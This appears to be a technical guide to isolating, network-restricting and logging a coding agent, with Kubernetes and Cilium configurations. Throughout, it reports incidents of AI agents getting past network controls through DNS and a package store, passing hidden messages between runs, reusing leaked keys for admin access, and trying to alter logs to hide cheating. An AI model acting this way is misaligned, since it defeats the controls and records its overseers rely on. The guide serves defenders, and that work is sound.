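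| Code the agent wrote, with reviewed packages | Only other test work by the same team | A machine to rebuild | A hardened container |
| Code or packages that outsiders can influence | Other teams' work or credentials | Stolen code or a break-in elsewhere in the company | gVisor or a microVM |
| Code from customers or strangers | Other customers' work | Other people's data | A microVM, on separate machines for sensitive work |

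A team can also limit what else runs on the machine. If the machine runs only one agent and is wiped after each run, code that escapes isolation can reach little of value, as long as the machine's own cloud identity has few permissions and its network access is restricted.

The build-repair agent belongs in the third row. It runs tests it has just edited and packages that outsiders wrote, on a cluster where other teams' pods hold credentials, so it needs gVisor or a microVM, preferably on machines reserved for agents. OpenAI moved to microVMs after the July incident, although that change alone would not have blocked its agents' route through the package store.

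Kata's extra start-up time is too small to decide the choice. Based on *Goldilocks Isolation*, it adds about 1.3 seconds to a 20-minute run, or under five minutes a day across 200 runs. Slower builds could add far more time. If each run includes ten minutes of compiling and testing, and that work takes 1.6 to 2.2 times as long, the 200 runs would need an extra 20 to 40 hours of machine time a day. The company should time its own builds under both methods before it chooses.

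One microVM per run is enough to protect the host. Starting a new one for each of the agent's 8,000 daily tool calls would add more than four hours of start-up time a day with Kata. Inside the microVM, the agent runtime can start each command under Landlock and seccomp, which stops a hostile test from altering the runtime's files and adds about 40 seconds a day at Sandlock's speed.

A team's cloud provider may determine whether it uses gVisor or Kata. According to Podala Narasimha, Google's managed Kubernetes service offers gVisor and Microsoft's offers Kata, but teams using Amazon's have to install and patch one of them themselves. Kata also needs processor features that some rented virtual machines lack.

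The separate service that builds the company's images needs the same protection, because it runs whatever commands an image definition contains. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, published on the gVisor project's own site, Perot and Chen (2026) built an image from untrusted code by running Docker inside gVisor. This required extra network settings and administrator rights within the sandbox, but they explain that those rights don't carry over to the host.

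### A hardened sandbox specification

Agent Sandbox, an open-source Kubernetes project, adds an object type for isolated workloads such as agents. The specification below adapts Podala Narasimha's example to the build-repair agent, with Kata as the runtime, more memory and disk space, and a temporary directory for compilers. Field names may change between versions.

```yaml
apiVersion: agents.x-k8s.io/v1alpha1
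kind: Sandbox
metadata:
  name: repair-run-0412
  namespace: agent-sandboxes
  labels:
    app.kubernetes.io/component: agent-sandbox
spec:
  podTemplate:
    spec:
      automountServiceAccountToken: false
      runtimeClassName: kata-vm-isolation
      securityContext:
        seccompProfile:
          type: RuntimeDefault
        runAsNonRoot: true
      volumes:
        - name: work
          emptyDir: {sizeLimit: 16Gi}
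        - name: tmp
          emptyDir: {sizeLimit: 2Gi}
      containers:
        - name: repair
          image: registry.internal/build-repair@sha256:<digest>
          securityContext:
            capabilities: {drop: ["ALL"]}
            readOnlyRootFilesystem: true
            allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
          resources:
            limits: {cpu: "4", memory: 8Gi, ephemeral-storage: 20Gi}
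          volumeMounts:
            - {name: work, mountPath: /workspace}
            - {name: tmp, mountPath: /tmp}
```

The `apiVersion` and `kind` lines only identify the type of object. The other settings each prevent something:

| Setting | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| `name` | Confusion between runs, because each run has its own sandbox |
| `namespace` | Inherited permissions, as long as nobody grants roles in this namespace |
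| `labels` | Gaps in network and monitoring rules that select pods by label |
| `automountServiceAccountToken: false` | Use of a Kubernetes token that the task doesn't need |
| `runtimeClassName` | Direct calls from the agent's code to the host's kernel |
| `seccompProfile` | Rarely needed system calls that an attacker could exploit |
| `runAsNonRoot` | Starting the container as its administrator |
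| `emptyDir` | Access to host directories, and files that outlast the pod |
| `sizeLimit` | Filling the machine's disk from the writable directories |
| `image` with a digest | Silent replacement of the image by another with the same name |
| `capabilities: drop` | Use of separate administrator powers, such as reconfiguring the network |
| `readOnlyRootFilesystem` | Changes to the compilers and other programs in the image |
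| `allowPrivilegeEscalation: false` | Gaining extra rights by starting a privileged program |
| `limits` | Starving neighbouring pods of processor time, memory or disk space |
| `volumeMounts` | Writes anywhere except the working and temporary directories |

The specification sets no network rules, which need a separate policy. It also doesn't limit the number of processes, so a test that keeps starting copies of itself could overwhelm the sandbox. Anthropic's Docker example allows 100 processes, but Kubernetes operators set this limit on the machine instead of in the pod.

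A specification also protects only the pods that use it. Podala Narasimha applies Kubernetes' "restricted" security standard to the whole namespace. The standard rejects privileged pods and any that would mount host directories or use the host network, but it does not require a particular runtime. A pod without the `runtimeClassName` line could therefore still start as an ordinary container unless an admission policy rejects it.

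### One sandbox per session

A session is one task for one user, which for the build-repair agent means one run. When the run ends, the software that started it should save the proposed patch and the logs and delete the sandbox. If the next run reuses the sandbox, it may find:

- source code and secrets from the earlier task
- packages, compilers or settings that the earlier run changed
- programs still running in the background
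- notes and instruction files that the agent reads when it starts

The instruction files are a particular problem because, like an agent's memory, they can carry an injected instruction into the next run.

Stages of a single workflow can also need isolating from each other. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes tests by Elad Meged of Novee Security on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. When several stages shared a workspace in OpenAI's Codex, a later stage trusted what an earlier one had written there. If one stage reads text from strangers, the workflow should therefore run the next stage in a new sandbox and pass it only the fields it needs, after checking them.

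Teams usually reuse sandboxes to save time. They can save most of that time with snapshots or sandboxes started in advance, provided they prepare these before any task's data arrives and give each sandbox to only one session. SideKernel starts a new microVM each time, but its `save` command copies changes into an image that later sandboxes use, so a harmful package installed before the save will reappear in them.

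The build-repair agent also loses its downloaded packages when its sandbox disappears. The read-only build cache from the earlier inventory can supply them, as long as a separate job fills the cache and no agent can write to it.

### Files that trusted programs act on

Isolation protects the host from code running in the sandbox, but it doesn't protect the sandbox's contents from the agent. Even in a microVM that it cannot escape, an agent can delete its working copy, read any secret left there and send source code to any service it is allowed to contact.

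The agent's output also leaves the sandbox. When a developer opens the changed project in an editor, the editor loads the project's settings, and a setting may start a program. What the agent wrote then runs with the developer's full permissions, even though the agent never escaped the sandbox.

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) reported such weaknesses in four coding agents: Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run, load or treat as safe. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* sorts the seven findings into four classes, which are the first four rows of the table below.

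The last row comes from separate research by the security company Wiz, described in ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools*. Wiz found the weakness, which involves symbolic links (files that point to other files), in six coding assistants.

| Class of weakness | What the defender should change |
|---|---|
| A list of forbidden actions misses some that the operating system offers | List what the agent may do and refuse everything else |
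| A settings file in the project can start a program | Stop the agent from writing to such files |
| A command counts as safe because of its name, whatever its arguments | Run it inside the sandbox too |
| A powerful local service, such as Docker, accepts requests from the agent | Remove the agent's access to the service |
| An approval prompt hides where a link leads | Show the real destination, and write only after approval |

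Cursor's developers and OpenAI fixed the flaws reported to them. Google accepted the two Antigravity findings as valid but rated them hard to exploit and did not patch them. Pillar Security, where Cohen and colleagues work, replied that the attacks only need a developer to trust a poisoned repository, an everyday risk with these tools.

Vendors also differed in how they responded to Wiz's report. Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed the weakness. Anthropic rejected the report because the user had trusted the directory and approved the edit, but current versions of Claude Code work out where a link leads. Windsurf wrote the file before its approval buttons appeared, so a user who refused could only undo the change. ITPro reports no evidence of attacks using the weakness.

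NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* addresses most of these classes. Its AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find weaknesses, treats three controls as mandatory:

- Block network connections except to known destinations.
- Block writes outside the agent's workspace.
- Block writes to configuration files everywhere, including inside the workspace.

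NVIDIA recommends that only a person edit the agent's configuration files, and that the agent be barred from changing them even with approval. These include files that start tool servers, run commands automatically or give the agent standing instructions. For other actions that break the sandbox's rules, NVIDIA recommends requiring a new approval each time.

NVIDIA recommends a separate kernel but does not make it mandatory. It bases this ranking on its team's experience, not published measurements. The July findings support the ranking, because a microVM would not have stopped an editor on the host from running a harmful settings file. NVIDIA also wants the operating system to enforce the rules, because an agent runtime can check the command it starts but cannot monitor what that command's child processes do.

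A shared folder lets host programs read the agent's files as soon as it writes them. Ghosh's sandbox instead requires a separate decision on each changed file before returning it to the host. Staged writes already serve this purpose for the build-repair agent, provided the job that applies the patch also checks it for links.

The build that tests the agent's pull request also runs the agent's code, so it needs the same isolation as the agent and should have no access to production credentials. Reviewers can read the change in a browser, or use their own sandbox if they need to run it.

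## Restricting network access, including through permitted services

A microVM doesn't limit where the build-repair agent's code can send data. Tuttle (2026) therefore argues in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* that a sandbox also needs network controls. Tuttle writes for Vercel, which sells sandboxes with a built-in firewall.

### Four permitted destinations

Without a network policy, Kubernetes lets a pod contact every other pod and usually the internet. Vercel's sandboxes also start with open internet access. It is safer to block all egress (traffic leaving the sandbox) and then allow destinations one at a time. Podala Narasimha also blocks incoming connections and gives the agent's pod no route to the Kubernetes API server.

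The build-repair agent needs four destinations:

| Destination | What the agent uses it for |
|---|---|
| Name server | Finding the addresses of the other three |
| Model endpoint | Calling the model, through a credential proxy that adds the key |
| Tool gateway | Reading the repository and the failed build's log |
| Package mirror | Installing packages from a copy inside the company |

Suppose the company runs the last three in a Kubernetes namespace called `agent-services`. With Cilium, widely used network software for Kubernetes, the sandbox's policy could look like this:

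```yaml
apiVersion: cilium.io/v2
kind: CiliumNetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: repair-egress
  namespace: agent-sandboxes
spec:
  endpointSelector: {}
  egress:
    - toEndpoints:
        - matchLabels:
            k8s:io.kubernetes.pod.namespace: kube-system
            k8s-app: kube-dns
      toPorts:
        - ports: [{port: "53", protocol: ANY}]
          rules:
            dns:
              - matchPattern: "*.agent-services.svc.cluster.local"
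    - toEndpoints:
        - matchLabels:
            k8s:io.kubernetes.pod.namespace: agent-services
      toPorts:
        - ports: [{port: "8443", protocol: TCP}]
```

The empty `endpointSelector` applies the policy to every pod in the namespace, including any that lack the expected label. Cilium then blocks all egress that the policy doesn't list. The last rule opens one port on everything in `agent-services`, so the company should run nothing else there.

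### Rules by address, host name and request

Under this policy the sandbox never connects to an outside address, but the model endpoint must reach the provider, so it needs its own rule. A rule that lists the provider's IP addresses will break when the provider changes them. It can also permit too much, because one address may serve many unrelated sites, as Vercel notes. Filtering only name lookups also fails, since a program can connect to a numeric address without a lookup.

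Cilium's host-name rules combine the two. When the model endpoint looks up the provider's name, Cilium reads the addresses in the answer and permits connections to them. The rule keeps working as the addresses change, but it also permits any other site at the same address. According to Podala Narasimha, Google's managed version accepts at most 50 addresses per name, and Microsoft warns that its version slows down above roughly 1,000 requests per second per pod.

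Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* describes how to filter encrypted connections without decrypting them. A program normally sends the name of the host it wants, unencrypted, at the start of the connection, and the firewall checks that name against the allowlist before passing the connection on. The encrypted request may name a different host, and some large hosting networks will deliver it there. Vercel therefore recommends allowing specific host names whose servers host nothing else.

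Like a credential proxy, an inspecting proxy decrypts the request so it can check the actual host, path and method. Vercel's firewall decrypts traffic only when a rule for the destination requires it.

Network rules are easy to misread. A Vercel rule that adds a credential to requests for one path still lets requests for other paths through, without the credential. To block those requests, a team has to add a final rule that rejects everything else. Permitting an address range also bypasses the host-name rules for that range, and a policy that lists only permitted ranges leaves name lookups unrestricted.

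### Name lookup as a route out

When a DNS server can't answer a query itself, it passes the query to a server controlled by the owner of the domain being looked up. The query can carry data out and the answer can carry data back, even if a firewall blocks every direct connection.

The security company BeyondTrust found this weakness in Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter, a service that runs code for agents. Its "sandbox" mode was supposed to have no network access but still permitted name lookups, according to The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026). Amazon called this intended behaviour. It told customers who need complete isolation to run the service inside a private network, and to filter lookups with a DNS firewall. (DNS is the system that translates names into addresses.)

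OpenAI had the same gap in September 2026, after tightening its network rules in response to the July incident. An agent in a training run had only an offline copy of the web. A proxy blocked its attempt to contact a public chatbot, but the environment's name server could reach the internet, and the agent used DNS lookups to question the chatbot instead. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the agent sent 18 more questions this way after one successful test. OpenAI has since limited lookups to approved domains and record types, according to Dalmacija Danas' *OpenAI zaustavio rad na najnaprednijim AI modelima*. OpenAI also added blocks at two independent layers and says either would have prevented the incident.

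Podala Narasimha's published example for agent pods lets them connect to only one outside host but look up any DNS name, which would leave this route open. The build-repair policy permits DNS lookups only for names inside the cluster, which the cluster's name server answers without querying other servers.

### What each permitted service can reach

An agent that takes over a permitted service gains that service's connections. OpenAI's package service, for example, gave agents the internet access that their sandboxes lacked. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) argues that teams usually judge an allowlist entry by what data could leave through it and overlook what the permitted service can contact.

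Suppose the company set up its four services before considering what an attacker could reach through them. The name server forwards lookups to the internet. The package mirror accepts uploads, fetches from any address on request, and holds a credential for all the company's cloud storage. Other teams' builds also use the mirror. The table shows how many systems an attacker who controlled each service could contact, or influence through the service's answers.

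| Service taken over | What becomes reachable | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Name server | The internet, through lookups | 1 |
| Model endpoint | The model provider; other agent runs | 2 |
| Tool gateway | Source control; the build-log store; other agent runs | 3 |
| Package mirror | The internet; cloud storage; other agent runs; other teams' builds; production, through the software those builds release | 5 |

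Counting each system once, the allowlist's four entries lead to eight more systems, and the mirror alone leads to five of them. Other agent runs appear in three rows because a compromised service can put injected instructions or altered code into its responses to them. Those runs lead to no further systems because they have the same four destinations. A compromised name server could also give other programs false addresses, but the table omits this because encrypted connections to the wrong server normally fail.

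Three changes to the mirror shorten its row:

| Change | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Neither the agents nor the mirror can write to the stored packages; a separate job adds new ones | Lasting changes to packages that others install |
| The mirror's credential can only read the package storage | Access to the rest of the cloud storage |
| The mirror serves only stored packages, and a network rule blocks its egress | Access to the internet |

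If an agent then finds a flaw that makes the mirror fetch an address of the agent's choice, as happened at OpenAI, the request fails. An attacker with full control of the running mirror could still send altered packages to any build that requests them, which could affect other agent runs, other teams' builds and production. Giving the agents their own mirror would limit the exposure to other agent runs. Many repositories have a lock file, which lists the exact version and checksum of each package, and a build that verifies the checksum will reject an altered copy.

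The agents also need a name server with no internet access. Together, the two changes reduce the eight systems to four: the model provider, source control, the build-log store and other agent runs.

The job that adds packages still needs the internet, but the agent has no route to it. Some companies will want to keep a mirror that fetches packages on request, because maintaining a complete store takes work. GitLab recommends restricting such a mirror's outbound traffic to the registries it serves and blocking the administrative and token routes that builds never use. It also advises treating any internal service that untrusted code can reach as internet-facing. This means the package mirror needs security patches as urgently as the company's public website.

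### Shared services as channels between runs

Agent runs that can write to the same service can use it to exchange information, whatever the service is for. In May, an OpenAI agent that lacked a file for its task left a note in the package store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" After OpenAI restricted requests to the store in early July, agents wrote messages in directory names instead. OpenAI eventually disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages.

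Files that agents leave in a shared store also remain after the run ends. On 19 July, agents running a different model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in a part of the cache readable without a login, and used it to regain administrator access. Agents had also replaced a trusted container image in the cache with their own. A later evaluation could have run that image, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

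Blocking one message format achieves little, as the directory names show. Removing the shared writable space is more reliable. Each run of the build-repair agent can read the common packages, but it saves its own files in a private cache that the company deletes after the run. Each run also needs its own credential, valid only for that cache. If all runs log in with the same credential, the service can't tell them apart, so it can't keep one run out of another's files. The software that starts the runs can create and delete 200 credentials a day automatically.

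An agent can partly write to a package mirror that downloads packages on request, even if the mirror refuses uploads, because a request in one run changes which packages are stored for the next. Filling the mirror with a separate job, instead of in response to agents' requests, prevents this.

Some channels remain because the work depends on them. The build-repair agent proposes code that other builds run, and a later run of the agent may read text from those builds' logs. Limiting each run to the failed build's log narrows this channel but doesn't close it.

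### The Vercel Sandbox flaw

On 12 October 2026 the security start-up AIR disclosed a flaw in the network filtering of Vercel Sandbox. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that code in the sandbox could get data out by sending a specially made digital certificate to a permitted server. While handling the certificate, that server contacted another server chosen by the attacker. The firewall did not block this because the sandbox itself connected only to a permitted destination.

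This type of weakness occurs when a filter checks the first connection but not what the permitted server does next. An attacker can exploit the server's normal handling of certificates without taking over the server. AIR had found no evidence of attacks using the flaw but could not rule them out. Vercel had no patch when Smalley's article appeared. AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman said the company had asked for time because it was unclear how to fix the problem.

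Until a vendor fixes such a flaw, its customers can reduce their exposure:

- They can cut off all network access for sandboxes that hold sensitive data and don't need a connection.
- They can send permitted traffic through a proxy that decrypts it. Tuttle explains that Vercel's firewall then opens a new connection to the destination, so a certificate from the sandbox should not reach the server. This follows from the design and still needs testing.
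- If they run the permitted server themselves, they can block its outgoing connections.

The build-repair agent's sandbox connects only to the company's own services, so the company can apply the last measure to all of them.

### Independent layers that the agent cannot change

Some network rules work only if the program they restrict follows them. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, written by the chief executive of the vendor Coder, describes a published scale that rates the enforcement of sandbox rules from 0 to 4. A proxy address in an environment variable scores 1, because a program can ignore it. A rule scores 2 if the program can't get around it but an operator could reconfigure it, and 3 if the kernel enforces it irreversibly.

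Even strict network rules have no effect if the sandbox that enforces them isn't running. GitLab offers a sandbox for the agents in its Duo Agent Platform that permits only a few fixed destinations and any domains the customer approves. If the job lacks the privileges to start the sandbox, the agent by default runs without these network rules, and the only sign is a warning in the job log. GitLab 19.6 added a setting that makes the job fail instead. Sandbox software can also contain mistakes. VPN Central's *Claude Code sandbox bypass could expose credentials and source code* covers two flaws in the network restrictions of coding-agent sandboxes and recommends additional controls outside the agent's process.

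A second, independent layer, as in OpenAI's plan for high-risk workloads, covers both cases. For the build-repair agent, the first layer could be a firewall on the host, outside the microVM, and the second a firewall run by the cloud provider around the machines reserved for agents. Cilium is a poor choice for the second layer because it enforces its rules on the same host, so an agent that took over the host could disable both layers. The layers should also have separate administrator credentials and separately maintained allowlists, because a wrong entry in a shared list would open both.

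The agent must not be able to change either layer. During the July incident, agents with stolen cloud credentials created public load balancers, which accept traffic from the internet and pass it to internal systems. OpenAI says this may have exposed part of its research infrastructure. Neither the agent nor any service it can reach should therefore have permission to edit network policies, routes or load balancers.

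Two layers give no protection against a service that both permit, so limiting what permitted services can reach matters as much as adding another layer.

### Working without live internet access

Blocking the internet makes some tasks harder and a few impossible. The build-repair agent can't search for an unfamiliar error message, read new documentation, install a package released that morning or test code against an outside service. Tuttle argues that complete disconnection makes many workloads impractical and recommends selective access instead, though Vercel sells such access.

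An impossible task can lead an agent to try to bypass its restrictions. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent a spreadsheet task it couldn't do, because the task depended on files in Google Drive, which the agent's network rules blocked. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually tried to exploit the package store. The build-repair agent should have a permitted way to stop and report what it lacks, and the company should count that as an acceptable result.

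Most of the agent's needs have a substitute for live access:

| What the agent needs | What usually suffices |
|---|---|
| Packages the project already uses | The package mirror |
| Documentation and known error messages | A stored copy that the company updates regularly |
| A package or page that isn't in the store | Approval of that one item |
| A response from an outside service | A recorded response, or a test that runs after review |

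Stored copies of web pages work when the information is public, many runs need it and it can be a few days old. The service providing them should return only stored pages. OpenAI's web cache could also contact live sites, and on 26 May agents used it with exposed credentials to create a relay application on Hugging Face, then sent a web search through the relay. OpenAI now limits high-risk workloads to a cached service and decides case by case whether other research workloads may fetch live pages.

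Case-by-case approval works when requests are rare and specific. If one run in 20 needs something that isn't in the store, the company gets ten requests a day, which take 50 minutes to review at five minutes each. After approval, a separate service should fetch the item and add it to the store, so the agent never gets its own connection. The reviewer has to read the whole web address, because an agent could hide data in it.

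Network access can also change during a run. Tuttle suggests opening a package registry during trusted setup and closing it before generated code runs. This suits tasks whose packages are known in advance, but the build-repair agent may discover halfway through that it needs another package, so it needs access to the mirror throughout.

OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models in offline environments on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), so even demanding work can continue without live access. To test how much live access helps its own agent, a company can give the agent a sample of past build failures, with and without that access, and compare how many it repairs. The runs with live access should use code that the company has already published and carry no credentials.

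## Keeping logs complete, attributable and out of the agent's reach

Permissions, isolation and network rules limit what the build-repair agent can do. To find out what it did within those limits, the company needs logs. A reliable log passes five tests:

| Test | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Complete | Every event that the company chose to log has a record |
| Unaltered | Nobody can change or remove a record without an auditor noticing |
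| Attributable | Each record identifies the run, the agent and whoever asked for the work |
| Timely | Records leave the machine within seconds, before an intruder can reach them |
| Readable | An investigator can find the relevant records among millions |

A log can be complete without being attributable. Many of OpenAI's workloads used one shared login for the package store, so even a complete record of logins could not have shown which run sent a request.

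### What each log records and misses

| Log | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's transcript | The text the model received, its tool calls and their results | Anything a command did without printing it |
| Tool gateway | Each call to a tool server, with its arguments and result | Commands in the agent's own shell |
| Credential proxy | Each authenticated request and the credential it used | Requests that go around the proxy |
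| Firewall | The time, destination and size of each connection | The content of encrypted traffic, and what the destination does next |
| Kubernetes audit log | Who asked the API server to do what, and whether it agreed | Anything that bypasses the API server, such as a program reading a secret already in its pod |
| Kernel sensor | New processes, file access and connections | The reason for an action, and events lost under load |

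The transcript is the best place to look for the sentence that prompted an action. According to Pirch and colleagues, it typically also contains the model's intermediate reasoning. The runtime keeps the transcript inside the sandbox, but the credential proxy handles every model call, so the proxy can save a copy outside the sandbox of exactly what the model received and returned.

The kernel sensor shows what a command did after the agent started it. In a microVM, though, system calls go to the guest kernel, so a sensor on the host misses most of them. The company has to run the sensor inside the microVM, where code that takes over the guest kernel can switch it off. Ghosh runs no sensor there for this reason and logs only what crosses the microVM's boundary. If an agent runs a script containing a hundred commands, that log shows the command that started the script and any connections the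 script made. The build-repair company can use both, treating the boundary logs as authoritative and the sensor's records as extra detail.

Sensors also differ in how well they identify a container. Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026) compared 13 kernel logging tools in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*. Linux's built-in audit system, auditd, records neither containers nor pods. Only Tracee and Tetragon record Kubernetes events such as the start of a pod.

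Some sensors can record the wrong file name. A program usually gives the kernel the name's address in the program's own memory, and the name can change after the sensor reads it but before the kernel does. Houssel and colleagues found that 282 of Linux's 407 system calls (69%) take at least one argument as an address, as do 30 of the 41 calls in Falco's attack signatures. A sensor can avoid this problem by attaching to the kernel's permission checks, which run after the kernel has copied the argument. Tetragon and Tracee support this.

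GitHub logs at several points in its Agentic Workflows:

- The firewall records connections and their destinations.
- The API proxy records authenticated requests and details of each model call.
- The MCP gateway and the tool servers record tool calls.
- Instrumentation in the agent's container records sensitive actions, such as reading environment variables.

The first three are outside the agent's container, so even an agent that controls the container can't edit them. The fourth is inside, so it is less trustworthy. GitHub designed the logs so that investigators could reconstruct a whole run, but it hasn't published any measurement of how complete they are.

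### The fields of one record

An agent's action can involve four parties: the model that chose it, the user who asked for the task, the runtime that holds the credential and the service that receives the request. Surapani and colleagues point out that these may all be different, so if a log identifies only one of them, anyone reading it has to guess the others.

Suppose Maria asks the build-repair agent to fix a build, and the agent needs a package that isn't in the company's store. A reviewer named Omar approves that one package. The service that fetches it could write this record:

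```
time:        2026-12-04 14:02:11.480 UTC
trace:       0412-17
run:         repair-run-0412
agent:       build-repair, image sha256:<digest>
requester:   maria
approval:    omar, 14:01:52, parser-kit 4.2.1
action:      fetch parser-kit 4.2.1
rule:        packages-v31, allowed with approval
credential:  registry-read
result:      stored, 84310 bytes, sha256:<digest>
written by:  fetch-service
```

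The trace number identifies call 17 of run 0412. The tool gateway assigns it, and the approval system, the fetching service and the package store copy it into their records, so an investigator can collect everything about the call with one search. The agent must not choose the trace number or the run name, because it could then log its actions under another run. Each service should identify the run from the credential it receives.

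Kernel events have no trace number, so the company has to match them to the agent's calls by pod, process and time. Matching by time alone can link an event to the wrong call, because a program that call 12 left running in the background may act during call 30. Recording which process started each new process resolves most of these cases.

If a failed overnight build started the run, rather than a person, the requester field should name that build. The credential field holds the key's name, never the key itself. This field is worth including because, in the flaw described earlier, Docker's proxy logged the connections it allowed but not which keys it added.

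*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a similar record with eight parts. Five cover what the model proposed, which rules applied, who approved the action, what ran and what changed. The other three cover the content the agent had read, the versions of its code, and any other agent that delegated the work. The approval part includes the prompt that the approver saw, and in production it should carry the approver's digital signature.

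Their record leaves out the model's reasoning because its form varies between models, it raises privacy concerns, and some providers' contracts may forbid logging it. OpenAI's monitors, by contrast, rely on reading it. A company with access to the reasoning can keep it with the transcript, where fewer people can see it and it can be deleted sooner.

Separate fields also make a log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a prompt injection in a synthetic log, then searched for the rule check on the harmful action. A text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search by field returned just the correct one. The researchers wrote the queries themselves and compared their system with very basic logging, so the gain over a mature log system is probably smaller.

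### Why the agent must not write the authoritative log

An agent that can write to a log can omit or falsify entries, and it may do so without an attacker's prompting. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from an automated grader. None of the observed attempts affected the logs that OpenAI's graders and monitors read, and OpenAI found little evidence that the models were trying to deceive human reviewers.

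This is a good reason to keep the authoritative log outside the sandbox, but it is weaker evidence that the outside logs were safe from every attempt. OpenAI says the models described their attempts very openly in their reasoning, which made the attempts easier to find. A model that wrote nothing about its intentions, or that succeeded in removing the evidence, would have been harder to catch.

The service that permits an action should record it, and should save the decision before the action starts. In Ghosh's system, the signer that decides on each command, connection and file change runs on the host, where the agent cannot reach it. It signs one record for the decision and another for the result. A demonstration run produced 102 signed records:

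| Type of record | Number |
|---|---|
| Decisions, on 7 commands and 39 connections | 46 |
| Results of those commands and connections | 46 |
| The sandbox's settings, and the start and end of the run | 6 |
| Connections refused by the sandbox's own rules | 2 |
| Use of a secret | 1 |
| A request for human approval | 1 |

The records passed verification, which means nobody had changed them after signing. Verification can't show that a record was true when it was signed. In all of Ghosh's published examples, the signer ran under the same user account as the software that manages the sandboxes, so another program running under that account could have signed false records. Giving the signer its own account prevents this, and a witness on another machine can detect later changes to the records.

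The build-repair company should send its logs to storage run by administrators who don't run the agents. The proxy, gateway and firewall need permission to add records there, but not to change or delete them.

### Detecting altered records

An intruder who reaches the log storage may still try to edit old records. Cryptography lets an auditor detect these edits but can't prevent them.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, which is 32 bytes long for the widely used SHA-256. Changing one character produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same one. In a hash chain, each fingerprint also covers the one before it:

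```
h(0) = a fixed starting value
h(i) = H( h(i-1), record i )
```

If an intruder changes record 500 in a log of 8,000, h(500) and every later value up to h(8000) change. But the hash function is public, so the intruder can recompute all 7,501 values and leave a chain that looks valid. To detect this, the auditor needs a copy of the original h(8000), stored where the intruder could not reach it. The company should therefore send the latest hash value and the number of records to separate storage at short intervals. An intruder can then rewrite only the records made since the last copy without detection.

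Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by altering a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. In both cases it missed the change to the final record, because no later record contained its fingerprint. The 90% detection rate depends on their choice of positions, since only the last record has this weakness. More seriously, the chain exposed none of the ten cases where they substituted a second, internally consistent history. Comparison with externally stored copies exposed all ten.

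They stored the outside copies on a public blockchain, at an estimated cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. A public blockchain suits disputes between organisations that haven't agreed on a trusted record-keeper. For a company's internal audits, they think write-once storage, where no one can overwrite a record, is enough.

The system makes an outside copy after every 100 events. The build-repair agent makes 8,000 calls a day, an average of one every 11 seconds, so 100 calls take about 18 minutes. An intruder could rewrite the records of all 100 before the next copy. Copying the latest value every minute would be safer.

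Message authentication codes (MACs) give some protection between copies. A MAC is a short code that a program computes from a record and a secret key, and nobody can produce a valid code without the key. If the key stayed on the machine unchanged, an intruder could steal it and forge old records. The logger therefore replaces the key after every record. In simplified form:

```
t(i)   = MAC( k(i), record i )
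k(i+1) = H( k(i) )
```

The logger computes the code t(i) for record i, derives the next key and erases the old one. An intruder who arrives after record 500 finds only k(501). Because the hash function can't be reversed, the intruder can forge new records but can't produce codes for the first 500. The auditor, who has kept k(1) elsewhere, can recompute every key and check every code.

If each record has its own authentication code, an auditor may not notice that an intruder has removed the last hundred records. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes Nitro, a kernel logger that avoids this by keeping a running code that covers all the records so far. Nitro encrypts its saved copies of this code so that an intruder can't cut the log back to an earlier point and present that point's code as the latest. It also updates the code as each event happens,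 because loggers that queue events first leave a short gap in which an intruder with full control of the machine can edit the queue.

A Merkle tree lets an auditor check one record without reading the rest. The logger hashes every record, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. To prove that a record belongs to the tree, the logger supplies the neighbouring hash at each level. A tree of a million records has 20 levels, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The proof therefore contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. An auditor who holds the root can use this proof to confirm, for example, a record about a disputed pull request.

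### Finding events that no log recorded

None of these methods proves that the log includes every event. A chain of 8,000 records looks equally valid whether the agent made 8,000 calls or 8,003. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not one of their goals, because an action that bypasses their recorder leaves no trace in it.

The company can look for gaps by comparing two logs that should match. Suppose the credential proxy recorded 412 requests to the source-control service, but the service recorded 415 made with the same credential. Three requests either passed through the proxy unrecorded or bypassed it. If they bypassed it, somebody has a copy of a credential that should exist only in the proxy.

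Three missing requests may have an innocent explanation, which should be ruled out first. The proxy may have retried a request and recorded it once, the two machines' clocks may differ, putting some requests on different days, or another program may use the same credential. Giving each run its own credential removes the last possibility. Trace numbers show which requests are missing. Comparing totals alone isn't enough, because three missing records and three duplicates cancel out.

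Other pairs of logs are worth comparing too:

| Compare | With | What a difference may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls in the model's replies | Calls at the tool gateway | The sandbox called a tool that the model never requested |
| Connections at the host's firewall | Connections at the cloud provider's firewall | Traffic got past the host's firewall |
| Runs that started | Runs with a closing record | Logging stopped partway through a run |

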